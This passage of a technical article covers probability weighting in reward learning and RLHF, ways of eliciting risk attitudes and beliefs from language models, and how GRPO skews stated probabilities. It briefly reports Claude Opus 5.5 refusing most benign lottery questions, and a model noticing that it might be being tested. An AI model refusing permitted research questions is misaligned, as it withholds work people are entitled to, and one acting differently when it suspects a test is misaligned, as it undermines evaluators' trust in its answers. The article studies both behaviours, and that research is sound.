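In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all behaviours identically. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the probabilities a person is acting on, it is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward function and the person's true one, and reward functions that far apart have almost nothing in common.

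A small mistake about a probability can greatly change the average reward. Suppose an action succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure then averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 1,000 for success and −8,991 for failure. No behaviour at those odds can distinguish the two functions, but if the chance of success is really 89 per cent, the second averages −99. The same problem can arise with a person who weights probabilities, because when an action has two possible results, they act as if the chance of the better one were w(p).

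The result is a worst case, and a learner that only considers rewards of ordinary size would avoid this example. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might restore some guarantees. They also object that the more hopeful theorem of Hong and colleagues measures error by the distance between the numbers that define two reward functions, because two functions can be very close by that measure and still rank every behaviour in opposite orders. Their other objection is that the theorem assumes only one reward function fits the data best. Neither objection affects the delivery example, where the best and worst rewards are fixed at 1 and 0. The error there is 0.19, which is not catastrophic but is too large to ignore.

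### Judging decisions instead of results

Developers who ask people to judge clips of behaviour usually assume that the judges add up the rewards within each clip. By that standard, a clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket rates highly, even if buying it was a bad decision. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that judges instead consider how far each decision falls short of the best one available. The paper calls this shortfall regret, which is unrelated to the regret theory that Loomes and colleagues used to explain cyclical choices.

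Fifty people watched short clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid and made 1,812 comparisons. By a standard measure, prediction error was 0.62 under the usual assumption and 0.57 under the new one, compared with 0.69 for a model that predicts an even split every time. Nothing in the van's world was random, so the comparisons can't show whether people weight probabilities.

Probability weighting matters for one theoretical argument for having judges compare decisions instead of results. For example, a safe action might bring 0, while a risky one brings either a loss of 10 or a win of unknown size, at even odds. Judges who compare results will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. If their answers contain no errors, the learner can't tell from them whether the risk is worth taking. It can tell from the answers of judges who compare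 decisions, because they will favour the risky action only if the win is worth more than 10.

But this works only if the judges value the gamble at its average. With the standard weights and linear utility, they prefer the gamble only if a win is worth at least 13.8. If a win is worth 12 to them, they will choose the safe action, and the learner will conclude that a win is worth less than 10. Questions about decisions can reveal how much outcomes are worth, but probability weighting can distort the answers.

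### Building probability weights into the learner

The obvious remedy is to let the learner estimate how people treat risk. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) observe that most inverse reinforcement learning assumes risk neutrality, although Allais and others gave reasons to doubt it. They cite as an exception a 2018 study by Sumeet Singh and colleagues, which used coherent risk measures that range from risk neutrality to concern for only the worst case. These measures can describe someone with w(p) = p², but not someone with the standard weights, who undervalues likely prizes and overvalues unlikely ones.

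In 2020 Minae Kwon and colleagues gave robots a model of their human partners based on cumulative prospect theory, which includes probability weights. In their user studies, it predicted people's risky choices better than a model of noisy rationality did. But the aim was to predict what people would do, which is easier than discovering what they want, because a wrong utility function combined with a wrong weighting function can predict the same choices as the correct pair.

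*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used prospect theory to learn rewards from comparisons. A simulated robot moves among pedestrians and chooses from seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. The researchers ran each action 50 times in each scene to estimate the distribution of its results, and described the results by five features, including progress towards the goal and the number of collisions. Simulated judges then compared actions. One learner assumed expected utility, and the other estimated the rewards and the parameters of prospect theory together.

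When the judges maximised expected utility, the simpler learner did better because it had fewer parameters to estimate from the same data. When the judges followed prospect theory, the learner that accounted for prospect theory improved steadily with more data, while the simpler one kept choosing worse actions.

The simpler learner can overestimate how bad a rare outcome is, such as a collision. Suppose a judge finds a 1 per cent chance of a collision exactly as bad as a short delay. The learner concludes that a collision is 100 times as bad as the delay. But Tversky and Kahneman's weight for a 1 per cent chance of a loss is 0.04, so with linear utility the judge considers a collision only 25 times as bad. If the chance of a collision rises to 10 per cent, a robot with the learned rewards will accept up to ten such delays to avoid it. The judge would accept about four, and someone with the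 judge's utilities who used the true probabilities would accept two and a half.

The second learner has the best possible conditions in this experiment because it assumes exactly the theory that generated the answers. Tung and colleagues call the results preliminary and leave tests with real people for later. They also score each learner against the action that the simulated judge would have chosen, so they treat probability weighting as something the robot should respect. A smaller problem is that they take the parameters from Tversky and Kahneman but the formula for w from Prelec. With 0.61 in Prelec's formula, a 1 per cent chance of a gain has a weight of 0.079, compared with 0.055 in Tversky and Kahneman's own formula, so the simulated judges give rare gains more weight than the estimates imply.

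Assuming the wrong kind of weighting can also produce false confidence. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learner that chooses among candidate risk attitudes. These attitudes transform probabilities, as in Yaari's theory, so there is no separate utility function to learn. Even when a simulated agent made the choice it preferred only 60 per cent of the time, the learner could still roughly identify its attitude after about 100 rounds. In another test, the agent's attitude depended partly on the worst 20 per cent of cases, and no candidate matched it exactly. The learner became virtually certain of the nearest candidate, which used the worst 30 per cent.

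### What KTO takes from prospect theory

Prospect theory has also influenced the training of language models. In 2024 Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It learns from single answers that people have marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need paired comparisons. KTO gives an answer a score r, the logarithm of how much more likely the model in training is to produce it than the original model was. It then compares r with a reference point z, which measures how far the new model has moved from the original overall. A good answer has the value

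λ_good · σ(β(r − z)),

and a bad answer has the value λ_bad · σ(β(z − r)), where σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry formula and β sets its steepness. Training tries to make these values as high as possible.

KTO uses prospect theory's reference point and its idea that each additional gain or loss matters less the further it is from that point. The two λs let a developer give bad answers more weight than good ones, much as loss aversion would. But KTO replaces Tversky and Kahneman's power function with a logistic curve and leaves out the weighting function w. If a judge marks a risky plan as bad because they weight its chance of success at 0.61 instead of 0.80, KTO uses the mark without correcting for that weighting.

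*Humanline* (2025) brings back the weighting function, but applies it to how often the model gives each answer. It proposes training on answers in the proportions that people perceive the model as producing them, with the usual distortion of the probabilities. This doesn't correct a judgement about a plan that may fail, so neither method would turn the learned 0.90 back into 0.71.

### What choices alone cannot separate

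To make that correction, a learner needs to know why the judges are indifferent between tomorrow for certain and a 90 per cent chance of today. Tomorrow may be worth 0.90 to people who don't weight probabilities, or 0.71 to people with the standard weights. It may also be worth 0.71 to people who distrust the robot and believe that its advertised 90 per cent chance is really 71 per cent. An even split among the answers could also mean that the judges weren't paying attention.

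In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that preferring simple explanations won't resolve this kind of ambiguity. Their learner has to infer from behaviour both what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions. Any behaviour can be explained by saying that the person wants exactly what they do and does it perfectly, or that they want the opposite and always fail. These absurd explanations can be about as simple as the right one, so the learner has to assume something about people that their behaviour doesn't show.

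One solution is to assume expected utility. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that risky choices alone then determine both the utilities and the amount of noise, provided that errors follow the Bradley-Terry model and the lotteries are varied enough. In principle, choices with this kind of noise would also reveal w. The log-odds of picking delivery today over a lost parcel measure the full utility gap, and the log-odds of picking a 90 per cent chance of delivery today over a lost parcel measure w(0.9) times that gap. Dividing the second by the first gives w(0.9). But this method depends on how often people choose a parcel that is certain to be lost, and the Bradley-Terry formula is least believable for such mistakes.

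To avoid relying on blunders, a developer can use the coin tosses from the trade-off method, which keep the decision weights constant. Repeating questions helps identify noise. A judge who gives different answers to the same question is noisy, while one who answers each question consistently but whose implied utilities change with the probabilities is probably weighting the probabilities.

Many learners don't make this distinction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that give each annotator a rationality parameter and direct questions to those whose answers should be most useful. An annotator who always refuses an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome, although expected reward favours it, may get a low rationality score. The developer then asks that person less often, and the remaining annotators are no longer typical in their attitude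 to risk.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many judgements used in reinforcement learning from human feedback don't express real preferences. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Their evidence doesn't concern probability weighting, but it shows that a developer's choice of which disagreements to treat as noise can change the data a great deal.

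Pooling answers from many people adds another difficulty, because a developer may be unable to tell what mixture of preferences produced the data. If everyone maximises expected utility, how often people choose each lottery can reveal the distribution of preferences in the population. According to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026), that remains true for one economically important class of other preferences, but not for weighted expected utility, which has few parameters and is close to expected utility. Even a modest departure from expected utility can therefore cause this problem.

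### Bonuses for annotators

The judges so far have been saying what they prefer, but paid annotators may have other reasons for their answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that when OpenAI selected annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human comparisons, it tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. This was a reasonable test, since OpenAI openly wanted the model to reflect the researchers' preferences, but it rewards candidates for guessing what the researchers would say.

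An annotator who gets a fixed reward for agreeing with the researchers, and nothing otherwise, should give the answer they think is more likely to match, whatever their w. But the answers then no longer show how strong the preference is. Suppose all the annotators think there is a 70 per cent chance that the researchers prefer answer A. They will all choose A, and fitting the Bradley-Terry formula will give an enormous gap in reward. If the annotators had reported their own preferences and split 70 to 30, the gap would have been 0.85.

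Probability weighting matters again if the annotator has a safe alternative. Suppose skipping a question pays 5 cents, and answering pays 10 cents if the answer matches and nothing otherwise. A risk-neutral annotator answers when they are more than 50 per cent sure. An annotator with the standard weights answers only when they are more than 64.5 per cent sure, so the reward model's training data leaves out many close comparisons.

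Developers often score annotators on only a few "gold" items, for which they already have a trusted answer, and base bonuses or penalties on the results. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) discusses how this becomes very expensive when annotators can see an AI system's suggestions and those suggestions improve. Checking a better suggestion makes less difference to the annotator's accuracy, so a larger bonus is needed to make checking worthwhile.

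Suppose an AI suggestion is right 95 per cent of the time, checking it raises the annotator's accuracy to 99 per cent, and the effort costs the annotator the equivalent of 2 cents. If every item counts, a risk-neutral annotator needs a bonus of at least 50 cents for a correct answer. With the standard weights and linear utility, 17 cents is enough, because the last few percentage points before certainty get a large weight.

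If the developer checks only one item in 20, the bonus becomes a compound lottery, because the annotator receives it only if the item is checked and the answer is right. The risk-neutral annotator now needs $10. With the standard weights, the figure is about $7.30 for someone who satisfies reduction and about $1.28 for someone who satisfies compound independence.

The lowest of these figures depends on annotators thinking about one item at a time and exaggerating the small chance of a check. Someone who expects to label 400 items in a day can expect about 20 checks, and may treat the total bonus as almost predictable and so behave more like the risk-neutral annotator. The results from Calford and Chakraborty's dot-counting question are also discouraging, because participants put in much less effort when their answer was unlikely to count.

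## Can the preferences and beliefs of language models be elicited in the same way?

Developers train language models on human judgements, but investigators can also question a trained model directly, asking it to choose between a sure sum and a gamble or to state the probability of an event. The answers increasingly matter in practice. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) gives the example of Robinhood, a trading platform that lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them. Investigators have therefore begun to measure how models respond to risk, mostly with questions borrowed from experiments on people.

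### One question at a time

A language model can answer each question in a fresh session, with no memory of the others. It can choose between A and B in one session and between C and D in another, so it can't hedge one answer against another. The single-question design that Harrison and Swarthout recommended is therefore easy to use with a model, and the investigator doesn't have to compare different people.

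In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) questioned twelve models in this way. In a typical question, Option A offered an expected return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and Option B offered 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The model had to reply with a single letter.

For the seven models with public weights, the researchers could measure the strength of a preference without repeating the question. Such a model gives a numerical score to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). At the standard setting, the odds that it answers A instead of B are e raised to the score of A minus the score of B. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, which describes how the model produces its answer, though it is a doubtful assumption about the errors of human judges.

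The scores may not measure how good the portfolios are. When the two portfolios were identical, GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet almost always chose the same letter, so Buchanan and Foster asked each question again with the letters swapped and used both answers to remove the effect of position.

Asking each question in a separate session can also change the answers. Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums of up to £12. When two of the models rated each sum in a separate session, their ratings grew roughly as the sum raised to the power 0.2, so they rated a £10 gain only about 1.6 times as high as a £1 gain. When the same models rated all the sums in one prompt, their ratings were roughly proportional to the sums. Ratings aren't choices, but the result resembles the contrast effects in human experiments. Separate sessions prevent hedging, but they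 also remove the comparisons that a model would have in many real decisions.

### Risk aversion and its possible causes

Buchanan and Foster fitted their models' choices with the formula μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a positive β means risk aversion. Every model had a positive β, but the estimates ranged from 0.003 to 0.011, which is enough to change some predicted choices. For example, the fitted formula predicts that GPT-4o would choose a portfolio with an expected return of 6 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 over one with an expected return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30, while GPT-4o mini would choose the riskier one.

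Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others often changed the odds that a model would choose one of the original two over the other. Such choices violate the "independence of irrelevant alternatives". This condition differs from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries rather than adding options to a menu. The study didn't test the axiom. It also didn't test probability weighting, since the models never saw the probability of any particular outcome.

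Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, ran a larger set of tests in which every gamble had even odds. In the basic task, a model chose between a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens, here an imaginary currency, and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens. For GPT-5.6 it was 9.49, which is effectively risk neutral. (The sure amounts rise in whole tokens, so a model that refuses 9 but accepts 10 has an estimated certainty equivalent of about 9.5.)

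They also rewrote the question in 37 ways that kept its content and added 31 different sentences that shouldn't affect the choice, such as one saying that a financial advisor would review the answer. For each set, they reported how far the certainty equivalent moved across the least variable 80 per cent of the versions. By this measure, the certainty equivalents for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 didn't move at all, while the one for Claude Opus 5 moved by about 0.9 tokens in each set.

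A model can be insensitive to wording and still not be risk neutral in general. When the average payout of the gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk neutrality to a certainty equivalent about 8 per cent below the average payout. Claude Sonnet 5's certainty equivalent went from about 10 per cent below the average to 24 per cent below.

Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they more often calculate the expected value and act on it. Most of the older models calculated it too, usually correctly, but more often based their choices on details of the scenario instead.

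A model's choices at even odds cannot show why it is cautious. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent of 7.57 fits expected utility if utility is money raised to the power 0.71, but it fits equally well if utility is linear and the model gives an even chance a weight of 0.38. Only the first explanation satisfies the independence axiom. A model that is risk neutral at even odds could also violate the axiom, because Allais-type choices depend on how it weights probabilities near 0 and 1.

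Some choices that look cautious may not reflect an attitude to risk. In one scenario, Opus 5 could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. It took the 14, although the gamble averages 45. An investigator who counted independent decisions as winnings would record extreme risk aversion. But Opus 5 wrote that it didn't value independent decision-making for its own sake. If so, making more decisions independently wasn't in itself a better outcome for it. Models' explanations of their choices aren't always reliable, so this too is only a possible reading.

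*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested whether models take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains, and also found that the scenario had a strong effect. Five models faced situations with three options of equal expected value. As the coach of a team that was level late in a championship game, they chose the safe tactic 89 per cent of the time. When the team was 15 points behind, they chose the riskiest tactic 86 per cent of the time. In a scenario about changing careers, the effect reversed, and they chose the safe option 42 per cent of the time for gains and 87 per cent for losses. The effect disappeared when Payne gave two of the models the options in purely mathematical form.

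This tests framing, but not independence or probability weighting. It doesn't isolate framing very well, because a coach who is far behind has good reasons to gamble that are unrelated to how they feel about losses.

### Imaginary payments and familiar puzzles

The models in these tests could not be paid money, so Mikaelson and colleagues tried to make the stakes more meaningful by telling them that their tokens would determine how many processor cores they or another AI received, or how strongly someone would steer their later answers towards helpfulness. For a human recipient, each token was worth $10. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those were towards the sure amount. People also tend to become more cautious when payments are real. But the models may have been responding to a more serious description, and Mikaelson and colleagues take no position on whether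 any of them believed it.

Another problem is that the models' training data includes descriptions of the experiments. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports what 28 models said they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected value is infinite, but people offer only small sums. Most of the models also offered small sums, with a median of $10 at one setting and $20 at another.

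Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which lowers its expected value to $21. At the first setting, 26 of the 28 models now offered the expected value. Many of them were therefore willing to pay more for the limited game, although the original always pays at least as much. This is inconsistent with any theory in which people prefer better prizes. The models probably gave a conventional answer to the famous puzzle and calculated an answer when the puzzle changed. The test doesn't measure independence or probability weighting, but it suggests that models may also give conventional answers to the Allais choices when the usual prizes are used.

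A model may also suspect that it is being tested. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers, whether it preferred $20 or $30. It wrote that it couldn't receive money and that the user might be testing whether it understood this. It decided to say it was indifferent, but then answered $30.

Mikaelson and colleagues met a different difficulty with Claude Opus 5.5, which refused to answer so often that they had to leave it out of their analysis. In the choice about making decisions without review, it refused in 89 per cent of calls when the gamble came first and in 1 per cent when the sure option did. Discarding the refusals would leave an investigator with answers to an unrepresentative selection of questions.

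### Probability weighting and the independence axiom

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, estimated probability weights for seven models. They gave the models a series of lottery choices designed for people and fitted Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula to the responses. By their own criteria, the fit was unreliable for two models. Among the other five, the formula's parameter γ ranged from 0.58 for Mistral-7B to 3.65 for Qwen2.5-7B.

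GPT-5-Mini had a γ of 2.89, which gives a 10 per cent chance a weight of about 0.001. People usually overweight such a chance. But Wang and colleagues told the two reasoning models, including GPT-5-Mini, not to calculate expected values, so the estimate describes how the model chooses without its normal method.

Next, they replaced the numbers with words such as "likely". To find the probability a model attached to a word, they offered it a choice between a prize with a known chance and the same prize with a chance described by the word, and looked for the known chance at which it took each option half the time. This is a matching probability, so the weighting function cancels. They then put the words into the original lotteries. A model with stable preferences should have chosen much as before, but the estimates changed. Some change was to be expected because the substitution was approximate.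 It used the nearest available pair of words and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1.

Tak and colleagues found almost no probability weighting in Qwen3-4B when it reasoned before answering. When they told it to act afraid, it gave little weight even to high chances of winning. An investigator who wants a single weighting function for a model therefore has to specify the role it is answering in.

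The same study directly tests the independence axiom, and models that reason first generally passed more often. But the test was easy. In the published example, both options pay $10 with probability 0.33, and otherwise one pays $30 and the other $20. Anyone who prefers $30 to $20 passes, including a person with the standard weights who makes the Allais choices. Tak and colleagues also told the models to maximise their winnings.

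A harder test would use choices like Allais's but with unfamiliar prizes and probabilities, and present each choice in its own session. The investigator could show each choice once as a plain list of probabilities and once as a two-stage lottery. A model that satisfies compound independence but not reduction should show the Allais pattern only in the plain version. No payment scheme would complicate the comparison. Even a clear Allais pattern would leave some doubt about the cause. As *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* explains, the pattern usually counts as a failure of independence, but on one analysis the agent satisfies independence and fails to rank all the options.

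Ambiguity aversion also complicates the elicitation of beliefs. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B strongly preferred a known 50 per cent chance of winning to an unknown chance. Its matching probabilities for red and for black would presumably add up to less than 1, as they do for an ambiguity-averse person.

### A score as a promise and a score as a training reward

An investigator could promise a model tokens according to a proper scoring rule, but this works only if the model wants the tokens and values gambles over them in the right way. If GPT-4.1's caution comes from curved utility, the quadratic rule should lead it to report about 0.71 for a belief of 0.75. If the caution comes from probability weighting, the model should report exactly one half for a range of beliefs around one half. If the model doesn't care about tokens, the promise has no effect, and the investigator might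 as well ask for the probability directly.

Developers can also use the score to train the model. They ask it for the probability of an event, score the answer against what happened, and adjust the model so that higher-scoring reports become more likely. This doesn't require the model to have any preference for a high score or any information about the scoring. Across many questions on which the event happens with frequency p, reporting p gives the highest average quadratic score. The same report maximizes a risk-neutral forecaster's expected score, but here the training procedure does the averaging. Training therefore pushes a model toward reporting p just as strongly if, in conversation, it prefers $9 to an even chance of $20 as if it prefers the gamble.

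Here p is the frequency among questions that the model treats alike. A model that ignored the evidence and always reported the overall frequency would be well calibrated but not very useful. The score also rewards a model for distinguishing between questions, because reports closer to 0 and 1 score better when they are justified.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) used this method to train GLM-4.5-Air, a language model, to forecast real events. The model searched news articles from before a given date, read some of them and reported a probability for each possible outcome. Its reward was the negative of the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared errors in these probabilities. Badly formatted output incurred small penalties. The training set was 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket.

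Training reduced the model's Brier score on 230 later events from 0.731 to 0.626, where lower is better and equal probabilities for all outcomes would have scored 0.771. The outcome the model rated most likely occurred in 50 per cent of events, up from 42 per cent before training. When Ye and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. Giving either model the articles found by the trained model, instead of those found by the original, improved its score by less than 0.02. So training mainly improved the model's ability to turn evidence into probabilities.

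Developers can also train a model to state how confident it is in its own answers, as Mehul Damani and colleagues did in 2025. The model then chooses the answer whose correctness it is forecasting, so if the Brier score were the only reward, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer prevents this. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states that confidence honestly, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its confidence honestly.

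### When training transforms the reward

Training favours honest probabilities only if it maximises the average of the score itself. Suppose a developer squares the quadratic score 1 − (x − r)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and trains on the result. The average reward is then

p[1 − (1 − r)²]² + (1 − p)(1 − r²)²,

and its derivative with respect to r is 4r(1 − r)(3p − 1 − r). The best report is therefore r = 3p − 1 when p is between 1/3 and 2/3. Below that range it is 0, and above it 1.

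| Frequency of the event | Report with the highest average squared score |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 1 |

When the reward is the square of the quadratic score, an honest report for an event with a frequency of 0.6 earns 0.587 on average, while a report of 0.8 earns 0.605. A person whose utility is the square of money would give the same reports under the ordinary quadratic rule. Squaring the reward therefore brings back the problem of risk attitudes, even if the model has no risk attitude itself. Training on the square root of the score would instead pull reports towards one half.

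Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every score, doesn't change the incentives. But Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, divides scores by a number that depends on the outcome. It samples a group of answers to each question, scores them, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result determines how strongly training encourages each answer.

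*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their scores. Suppose an event has a 60 per cent chance and the model's two reports are 0.6 and 0.7. If the event happens, 0.7 scores higher by 0.07. If it doesn't, 0.6 scores higher by 0.13. The honest report, 0.6, therefore scores 0.01 higher on average. But after the division the size of the difference no longer matters, and training favours 0.7 because it scores higher 60 per cent of the time. The same thing happens with 0.7 and 0.8, so training keeps pushing the reports towards 1.

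Larger groups don't remove the problem. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derive an approximation for large groups in which each outcome's influence is divided by the typical spread of scores when that outcome occurs. If the reports cluster around r, this amounts to multiplying the true odds of the event by r/(1 − r). When the event has a 60 per cent chance and the reports are honest, training pushes the reports towards 0.69. Once they reach 0.69, it pushes them towards 0.77. Because the divisor changes as the model learns, the transformation isn't fixed, as squaring would be.

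In a simple simulation, Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO drove reports to 0.01, the lowest permitted value, when the event was less likely than not, and to 0.99, the highest, when it was more likely. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. With GRPO, the model's stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 29 percentage points on average. Removing the division by the standard deviation reduced the difference to about 4 points. PPO and RLOO, two other common methods that don't divide by it, did about as well. These experiments rewarded the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, and calculations with the Brier score showed a similar bias.

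Ye and colleagues show that, with more than two outcomes, the division can make forecasts too extreme, flatten them, or shift probability from one outcome to another. In their training runs, it made forecasts too extreme.

Other changes to the reward can matter. Some reinforcement learning is deliberately risk-sensitive, and maximises the average of a curved function of the reward or the average reward over the worst cases. Developers who use the logarithmic score often set a minimum probability to avoid infinite penalties, but Ye and colleagues note that the score is then no longer exactly proper. For example, with two outcomes and a minimum of 1 per cent, the best report is 100 per cent whenever the true chance is above about 97 per cent.

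Winkler's remedy for human forecasters also works here if the transformation is fixed and known. For example, a developer whose method squares the reward can supply the square root of the score. GRPO has no fixed transformation to invert, so Ye and colleagues left out the division. A developer who monitors only accuracy might not see the need to do this, because in both studies the division made the stated probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome given the higher probability was the right one.
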